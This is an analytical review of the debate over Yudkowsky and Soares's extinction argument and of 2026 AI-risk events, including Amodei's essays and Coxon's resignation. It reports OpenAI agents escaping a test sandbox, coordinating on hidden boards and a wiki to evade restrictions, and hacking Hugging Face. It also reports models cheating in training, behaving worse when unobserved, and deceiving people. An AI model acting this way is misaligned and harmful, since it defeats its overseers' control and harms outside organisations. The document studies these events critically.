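| A superintelligence could destroy humanity | Argued, by comparison with chess, armies and other species |
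| It would almost certainly want something that kills people as a side effect | Argued, mainly by comparison with evolution |
| All existing plans to prevent this would fail | Argued, by comparison with probes, reactors and computer security |
| Nobody can soon build a superintelligence that lacks long-term goals | Mostly assumed |
| Waiting for clearer warnings gains nothing | Mostly assumed |
| AI will pass quickly from below human ability to far above it | Two sentences in the introduction |

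The verdict on long-term goals is slightly harsh, because the point about training and wanting is an argument that AI would have them. But Stockfish only plays to win the current game, so it doesn't show that a machine able to cure cancer must have its own plans spanning years. MIRI evidently thinks the premise needs defending, since goal-directed behaviour is one of the five main points in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). Companies are also trying to build AI employees that work independently, so they may create long-term goals in AI even if a superintelligence wouldn't need them.

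### Is there any evidence?

Some reviewers objected that the book offered analogies where it needed evidence. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu wrote that a book with this title ought to be full of evidence (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). Critics of these three reviewers say that the reviewers' own work will destroy the world. The *New York Times* reviewer made a complaint that was easier to answer, that the book failed to define "superintelligence" or "intelligence". A defender whom Zvi quotes found the definitions on pages 4 and 20.

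Collier thought Yudkowsky and Soares used evidence only when it suited them. They describe how Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, became hostile to a journalist in 2023, but they don't mention that companies have since made such behavior very rare. Collier also pointed out that Yudkowsky already expected AI to have alien values in 2006, when he assumed that people would write its code by hand and that its values would change suddenly as it improved itself. Now he and Soares draw the same conclusion from the fact that AI is grown rather than written by hand. They could reply that a superintelligence is dangerous however people make it, but then their chapter on how companies make AI supports their conclusion less than it seems to.

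El Louadi (2025) went further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper dated 30 November, and concluded that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic behaviour by autonomous AI, or misalignment that ordinary methods couldn't fix. People had devised every major advance in AI design since 2023, and progress had followed smooth curves that depended on the computing power they supplied. Spending on research had risen from $52 billion in 2021 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6.

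The MMLU figures are weak evidence of a slowdown, because scores are capped at 100 per cent and gains have to shrink as models get close. El Louadi also says the book predicts disaster within a decade, but Yudkowsky and Soares give no date.

Some of the paper's other claims went out of date within a year. METR found that AI was probably speeding up progress at Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that progress comes entirely from human ideas and money. But people were still directing that research, so it was not the self-sustaining process that Good described. Google DeepMind had also seen no such speed-up. The break-ins of July 2026 showed that AI systems could attack other organisations without permission, but not that the systems had a plan to take over or that developers couldn't correct the behaviour.

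El Louadi also argued that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical of one. But Good was writing about machines that can do AI research. A computer in 1985 would have failed to improve itself whether he was right or wrong, so most of those sixty years are not evidence for or against his argument.

### Would a superintelligence win?

Reviewers disagreed about which premise was weakest. The reviewer for The Argument, a parent, thought Yudkowsky and Soares were clearly right that a superintelligence could defeat us, and compared us to small children who plot against their parents without realizing that clues such as superglue on their hands give them away. But the book left the reviewer unsure whether controlling an AI's goals would be like training chatbots to be kind to people in distress, which they still don't do reliably, or like training them to answer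 "four" when asked for two plus two, which they do every time.

The reviewer for Understanding AI accepted that nobody can reliably give AI the right goals but doubted that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that it would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design new forms of life. Yet they also use evolution to show that some processes are too complex for anyone to predict, however clever. If that is true of living things, a superintelligence would have to do experiments, which take time and often fail. It would also start with far fewer resources than governments have. The Manhattan Project's physicists were cleverer than the politicians they worked for, but the politicians kept control because only they could pay for the factories.

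In their online supplement, which Kraus quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would simulate much of what people test by experiment, and would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. That could save a lot of time, but nobody knows how much. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also limited, because a handful of physicists, unlike a superintelligence, could not make thousands of copies of themselves to run the factories.

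Understanding AI's reviewer also thought people could defend themselves with other AI systems. Anyone can match a chess program by running a second copy and playing its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep the other systems on their side either, and that the systems might cooperate with one another. This reply depends on their claim that alignment is nearly impossible. If developers can align some systems fairly well, those systems could help contain the rest.

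### One chance or many

Collier mainly objects that the book depends on a fast takeoff without defending one. If AI improves gradually, engineers can study each system, correct its faults and apply what they learn to the next. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but language models have spent years there. MIRI's example of a fast takeoff is Go, where programs went in about a year from never beating the worst professionals to never losing to the best. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself, so Go is a poor guide to how quickly AI will master everything else.

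Alexander liked the book much more than Collier did but had a similar complaint about Sable. The story relies on an invented technique that lets an AI become far more intelligent by using more chips at once. He thought that without it, many competing systems would improve over several years, as in *AI 2027*. He said he had argued with Yudkowsky and Soares about this before and still didn't understand why they expected a single AI to become dangerous so suddenly.

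Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and he is partly right. However slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and every earlier test will have been on systems that couldn't. In their supplement, he and Soares compare relying on those tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. But the speed affects how much people can learn from the tests. If progress is slow, the last safe system will be very similar to the first dangerous one, and people will have the safe one to help them. The gradual improvement of the past few years favours Collier, although it can't show what will happen once AI does most AI research.

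Kraus thought Yudkowsky and Soares also underestimated how the rest of the world would change. In their story, there are still no meaningful laws on AI by the time Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, hundreds of companies adopt the model without question, and spies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. By the autumn of 2026, California and the European Union had rules that covered loss of control, and several companies had publicly admitted that their models had broken into other organisations. People were more alert than in the story, as Kraus had expected, but they noticed the break-ins only after the models had got in.

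### The title and the odds

In the text, Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, but the title leaves out that condition. Their claim leaves open what would happen if people built one in thirty years, after learning much more. The title follows from the text only if we also assume that nobody will learn enough in time.

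Yudkowsky and Soares put humanity's chance of surviving a superintelligence at roughly 0.5 to 2 per cent, according to Zvi. Kraus thought their case left three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what people will do before anyone builds one. If there is an 80 per cent chance that alignment fails, an 80 per cent chance that the AI then takes over, and an 80 per cent chance that nothing people do beforehand prevents this, the chance of disaster is about 51 per cent. For it to reach 98 per cent, which would leave a 2 per cent chance of survival, the three estimates would have to average more than 99 per cent. The reviewer for The Argument, who agreed with about half of the book, wrote that it "ends up proving a fair bit less than what it states".

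Defenders answered that Yudkowsky and Soares would do people a disservice by hiding how confident they were. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, asked critics to be equally hard on those who are sure that people could control a superintelligence. Zvi wanted to add "probably" to the title, but still thought a 98 per cent chance of everyone dying was far less absurd than a 2 per cent chance. These are good replies to a confident optimist, but they don't help a reader who finds both figures too extreme.

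The danger would deserve attention at much lower odds, as Price argued about AI in general, but the proposed treaty depends more heavily on the high figure. Someone who is almost certain that a data centre will kill everyone may accept a risk of nuclear war to destroy it, but someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent has to consider whether the airstrike is more dangerous than the AI.

Yudkowsky thinks the extreme message is also more persuasive, because it sounds strange to tell people that AI might end all life and then ask companies to agree to voluntary audits.

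### The Harvard survey

Soares presented the argument at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026, and the audience answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised objections, including that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better than older designs would. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

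The survey asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went ahead "largely unimpeded". Of the about 180 people who attended the event, 129 answered before it and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range in their calculations. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent and the mean from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The mean is a better measure of the size of the change because the median could only move by whole ranges.

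| Heard or read about the subject before | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

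Newcomers changed their estimates the most, and none of the self-described experts raised theirs. Only two experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the objections more convincing than other people did. The experts may also have heard all the arguments before.

The audience also became more confident in their estimates, with the share who felt "very" or "completely" confident rising from 17 to 28 per cent. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 per cent. Because people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, Kestin and Soares concluded that they had really changed their minds, although a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could produce the same pattern.

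The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already 50 per cent when they arrived. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5 per cent. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that people may have felt pressure to agree after the talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results would look more favourable than they should.

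The study also had no control group. Newcomers might have moved just as far the other way after an hour with a critic such as Melanie Mitchell, which would suggest that they were easy to persuade rather than that Soares's case was strong. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, so the change may have faded. Soares also had an interest in the result, because he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The survey is fair evidence that an hour with a committed advocate can raise concern among interested newcomers that same evening. It can't show how the book affects people who read it alone, or the much larger number who would never read it.

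### The charge of inciting violence

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. Prosecutors say he also went to OpenAI's headquarters, threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. According to court documents reported on by the Associated Press, he had written about "our impending extinction" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

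He faces federal charges and eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. On 8 July the court heard that his diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion, which in California means treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyer was not seeking it at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

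Some people blamed the attack on those who warn about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a White House comment that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". The investor Garry Tan blamed an ideology built partly from "books predicting certain extinction" (Tan, 2026, *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*). Tan also called the suspect a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) reports that PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, denied that he had ever been a member.

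The suspect's writings are some evidence that he feared human extinction, but they can't show that this book caused the fear. He could have heard the same warning from Hinton, Musk or Altman himself. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalled that statement after Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". If the defence is right about psychosis, the warnings may have mattered less than his illness. One attack can't show how much such warnings raise the risk of violence, but even a small increase would matter if millions of people hear them.

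The Dossier made a more general version of the charge, which doesn't depend on what the suspect read. It accepted that the groups' condemnations seemed sincere, but thought their beliefs left them in a "logical trap". If a few executives really are about to kill everyone, some listeners will conclude that they should stop those executives by any means. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told KTVZ that it is "not unusual" for movements to produce a radical flank.

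But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is a reason not to carry out such attacks. They think everyone dies if *anyone* builds a superintelligence, so hurting one executive would achieve nothing while other companies carried on. It would also make the treaty they want harder to get, since governments are unlikely to negotiate with a movement they associate with firebombs.

The airstrikes in the TIME essay are harder to explain away, because Yudkowsky did propose using force. In a debate after the attack, the engineer John Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's words were violent rhetoric that had helped cause it. The host, Shapira, replied that the movement's leaders don't call for lawless violence and support force only as a last resort, when someone flagrantly violates an established government policy. The distinction is real, since most people who accept that states may enforce treaties don't think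 private citizens may throw bombs, but a frightened reader could miss it.

Soares and Yudkowsky both responded to the attack. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi linked to a long reply by Soares and to Yudkowsky's latest answer on violence, "one of many over the years". Some critics had complained that people in the movement kept saying violence wouldn't work when they should have said it was wrong. Zvi answered that almost everyone in the movement agrees it is immoral, and that they discuss whether it works because that is less obvious.

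## Warnings from inside Anthropic (2026)

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote as outsiders who wanted to stop the leading AI companies. In 2026, some of the most widely read warnings came from inside one of those companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published four essays about AI's risks and what to do about them. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly, and colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he had written.

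### A country of geniuses

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January. In it, he asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working ten times as fast as anyone else, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks AI could amount to one within a year or two. He starts with the question a national security adviser would ask, whether the new country is hostile, and then discusses terrorists, dictators and lost jobs.

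AI companies have seen their models deceive people, blackmail them and cheat. Amodei cites this behavior in reply to people who think AI can't turn on its makers, because it is trained to follow instructions and robot vacuum cleaners don't murder anyone. He also disagrees with pessimists who argue, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that training on many kinds of task will make a model seek power. Amodei thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. Their argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models learn many humanlike characters from text and that later training mostly selects among these.

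His own argument doesn't depend on a particular story about how AI goes wrong. He argues that models develop strange behaviour that nobody predicts. Some of it will be persistent, some of that will be destructive, and the damage will grow as the models become more capable. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to eliminate the other players. This argument is harder to refute than the pessimists' version because he claims less, but it also gives readers no way to work out how likely any of it is.

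Amodei's best evidence comes from Anthropic's own experiments. In one, researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling it to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them understand the environments. In another, researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was testing it, and it behaved worse. The model showed a mild form of what Bostrom had imagined, a machine that behaves well only when observed, but no sign of a long-term plan.

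He distanced himself from what he called "doomerism". He described the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling, and blamed the "least sensible voices" of 2023 and 2024 for using quasi-religious language and provoking a backlash. He thought humanity's odds were good if people acted carefully. His criticism of those voices may be good advice about tone, but sober analysis can also lead to a high estimate of the danger, and the loudest pessimists' manner doesn't show whether they were right. For the time being, he wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and stricter laws if stronger evidence of danger appeared.

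Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Lawfare wanted legislators to match Amodei's humility about what nobody yet knows. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted the passage where Amodei names AI companies as a danger, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. Quartz thought the essay also read as a "positioning statement". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought it suited readers who knew the basics and trusted the source. It slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic, but he also saw major problems in it.

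By June, Amodei thought the stronger evidence now existed, at least for cyberattacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wrote that disclosure was no longer enough and proposed treating AI models like aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful ones for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block the release of any that failed. The newsletter *AI #173* called the essay "another soft-pedaling essay".

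### The agents that got out

The summer's largest incident began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced to show the most they could do. In July the agents got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated, and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported its findings in late August. METR found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, and that some 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, looking for ways around the test.

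The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that some of them ran experiments that put their own scores at risk because the results might help the group. The agents broke into computers as a means to a good test score, which partly fits instrumental convergence. But the usual form of that argument also predicts that a machine will protect itself, and some of these agents did the opposite. An agent that pursues only the result has little reason to protect itself if another copy can finish the job.

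Franzen also reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki, where they swapped answers and tips for getting around restrictions. Researchers then found at least ten more websites that agents had used in this way. They also linked agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded to RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face became public.

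Anthropic's models had also broken into three outside organisations, but ABC News noted that people had disabled some guardrails in both companies' cases. So the incidents don't show that an ordinary chatbot is likely to attack anyone, and they fall well short of the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, because the companies regained control. They are more worrying as evidence about how companies supervise their models. As Zvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had trained models for months while they could reach a shared message board, and discovered this only after the hacking. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

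On 28 July, before most of these details were public, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary, but did not say that it already was. Fortune (2026) named Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

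Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures. On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the 1,134 signatories in that copy, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Nearly a quarter were anonymous. The letter is therefore good evidence that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a way to slow AI development, and weaker evidence about people at Google and Meta.

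*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, partly because of the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents. The incidents were reason enough on their own, so it is hard to say how much the signatures added. The pause was also short. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

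### Coxon's post

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, so his job was to make models more capable. In September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. Nolan dates the post to a Monday, but most reports, including The Philadelphia Inquirer and another Fortune article (2026), date it to Tuesday the 8th.

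Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, and he asked researchers who stayed to demand different conditions.

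He offered no new evidence about the danger. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but worried that it would. He also said models now routinely detect when someone is testing them.

The replies from inside Anthropic attracted as much attention as the post. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* adds, as many reports did not, that Hubinger thought today's models posed little risk and was worried about a superintelligence that emerged as AI improved itself.

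Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that developers had no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. This could be because people worry more as they learn more. But Anthropic's founders were already worried when they started the company, so its longest-serving staff may have been unusually worried from the beginning.

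Within days the post had more than 100 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared this with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. A report in Fortune (2026) said Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but one person can account for several views.

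Lichtenberg doubted that the argument explained the difference, since more senior people had made it before. He suggested instead that people already angry with AI companies may have been readier to believe that those companies were gambling with their lives. In February and March 2026, polls had found majorities opposing new data centres for the first time, largely because of electricity prices. He also considered an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a belief that seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

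Both explanations probably matter here, but neither accounts for Hubinger's support. A former employee who says his old company has no plan may have a grievance, but readers have much less reason to dismiss the claim when the person in charge of making the plan agrees. Sharma didn't have that support in February, and nobody had yet heard of the attack on Hugging Face. Because all of these things changed between the two posts, we can't tell from view counts which change mattered most.

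### Ten per cent

Surveys in Hubinger's field had found estimates comparable to his for years. His figure alarmed people because most of them had never heard one like it from someone who was building the technology. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 10 per cent can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about something that has never happened, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

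The laboratory's reading is right about where the number comes from. Boeing can count crashes, but nobody can count extinctions. Hinton, who has given such estimates himself, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The number also combines two guesses:

chance of extinction = chance that someone builds a superintelligence × chance that it then kills everyone

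Someone who is certain that a superintelligence is coming, and gives people a 90 per cent chance of surviving it, gets 10 per cent. So does someone who thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance of anyone building one in time but that survival would then be a coin toss. They would give very different answers if a government asked them whether to allow it. (The formula leaves out extinction by weaker AI, which Hubinger thought much less likely.)

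But uncertainty doesn't make the risk smaller. An engineer who thinks a danger is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent should still plan for 10 per cent. Spread evenly over a decade, that is about 1 per cent a year, roughly the risk NASA's engineers saw in a single space shuttle flight. If anything, the comparison with Boeing understates the problem, because people can't opt out of extinction the way passengers can refuse to board an aircraft.

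Another reason for insiders to be calmer about the number is that they think they can change it. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their systems. An insider's estimate of 10 per cent is therefore partly a forecast of how well the companies will behave. Outsiders could reasonably ask why those companies don't stop until the number is lower, and the usual answer is that a less careful company would overtake them. The Next Web called this a trap, since each company can believe in the danger and still think that stopping alone would make things worse.

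In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport was furious at this reasoning but didn't share the fear behind it. Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. He thought that by "AI" Hubinger really meant one narrow kind of system, an agent that has hacking tools and few safety checks and runs for days without supervision. He noted that OpenAI had scanned tens of millions of records of its ordinary coding agents and found no serious incidents. He wanted companies to stop building the dangerous kind, and thought they would lose almost nothing by doing so.

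This is a useful correction to talk of AI in general, and it describes the Hugging Face attack fairly well. It fits the wiki less well, because the agents there were supposed to have effectively read-only access to the internet and found a way to write. Companies also have a reason to test models with the safeguards off, since otherwise they can't learn how much damage someone could do with a model after removing them. Hubinger was worried about future systems, and the safety record of today's coding agents can't show whether Newport is right that those systems will never exist.

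### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective".

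The agents had done little economic damage. Amodei worried that a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that worse could follow as AI improved. The 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he was right. The warning depends on the agents' hacking skills improving quickly, without matching improvements in their behaviour or other people's defences. It is more specific than most warnings about loss of control, which makes it easier to check, although "the entire internet" doesn't specify how many computers would have to be hijacked.

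His plan has three steps, which he said need not happen in order.

| Step | What Amodei proposed | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts such as METR work inside each company with access like an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic committed itself in the essay and has begun; OpenAI promised the same within hours |
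| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI progresses | No binding limits |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it | The United States and China set up a channel for reporting incidents |

Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Such evaluators matter because no company will slow down based only on a rival's word. But their access is only useful if they can also tell the public what they find, and Anthropic's cuts to METR's November report show that this isn't guaranteed.

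Much of the coverage made the essay sound stronger than it was. The headline in Berkowitz (2026), *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, fairly summarizes what Amodei wanted for the industry, but Franzen pointed out that the one step Anthropic had committed to would not slow its own training. Amodei wrote that pacing means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders enough time to confirm that they have, rather than halting progress. In *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, Chen (2026) quotes him as saying "we owe it to humanity to try".

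Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Ng had made a similar point in 2015. Amodei now thought the models were a "gold mine" for researchers, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a sensible account of when research pays off, but it has a weakness as a policy, because governments and companies also need time to prepare. People who wait until AI has visibly escaped are also relying on the first escapes to be harmless, as these more or less were.

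### Selling fear

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public. Nolan reported that by September it was aiming for a mid-October listing that could value it at almost $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing its own offering at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Axios found that many people took Hubinger's post for either a disastrous blunder or "fear marketing". Such a post could work as marketing because investors who hear that a product might overpower humanity will also infer that it is very powerful.

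In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) makes a better version of the criticism, one that holds even if the warning is sincere. Karpf, who has spent years dissecting essays by technology executives, objected to letting the industry police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition. It had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. If everyone slows down together, the leader stays in the lead. Amodei's essay says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

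Other critics complained that Amodei had not gone nearly far enough. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026), the columnist Parmy Olson wrote that if Amodei really agreed with Coxon, as he had said on television that Sunday, he would stop Anthropic's research on self-improving AI. There was a precedent in 1974, when leading biologists called a voluntary halt to some gene-splicing experiments because they feared the results. Olson didn't think stopping would ruin the company, since most businesses had no use for a superintelligence and wanted help with the cheaper models they already had.

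Olson and those who saw the warnings as marketing disagreed about whether the danger was real, but both noticed that Anthropic's actions didn't match its words. The Next Web had tracked the mismatch for months. In February, weeks after Amodei's first essay, the company dropped a commitment from its safety policy. In April, a version of its Mythos model got out of a controlled test environment.

The easiest way to judge whether a warning is marketing is to look at what the speaker loses by making it. Coxon's departure is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned a stake in OpenAI, though he had accused that company as well.

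Hubinger's post is easier to explain as candour than as advertising. A company might want investors to think its product is dangerously powerful, but it is unlikely to want them to read, weeks before they decide whether to buy shares, that its head of alignment has no plan for controlling that product. American law also requires companies to disclose serious risks before they sell shares, so buyers could later use such a statement in legal claims against the company. However, Hubinger kept his job and presumably any shares he had, so he gave up less than Coxon.

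Three days before Amodei's essay, Nolan reported that OpenAI's public offering had slipped towards 2027. The day after the essay, Sam Altman reportedly agreed that the industry should slow down, and he also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. Since the delay had already been reported, his statement was a smaller concession than it first seems. Amodei gave up some secrecy by letting evaluators in, but little else that month. Anthropic filed publicly for its offering on 26 October.

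In his November essay, Amodei moved partly towards Olson's position. He proposed laws with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He still thought a pause was impossible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he ever came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

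This evidence about motives doesn't bear on whether the danger exists. A company with a financial interest in calling its product dangerous could still be right, even though tobacco companies, which had a financial interest in calling cigarettes safe, were wrong. Given Anthropic's interests, a reader can fairly conclude that its word isn't enough and that the case has to rest on things outsiders can check, such as METR's investigation of the agents.

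### Washington responds

Politicians reacted to Coxon's post within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg thought no earlier resignation had produced a similar reaction. The post clearly prompted some of these remarks, but Bernie Sanders, who is often mentioned with Cruz, had already been working on a bill to pause AI.

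It is less clear that Coxon prompted Amodei's essay. Olson treated the essay as a response to Coxon, and the timing fits. But both reasons Amodei gave predated Coxon's post, and he had already signed the July letter, from which he took the phrase "pacing the frontier". On 6 September, two days before the post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had come out in favour of slowing down. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published and how many people read the essay, but the idea of slowing down was already circulating among AI company leaders.

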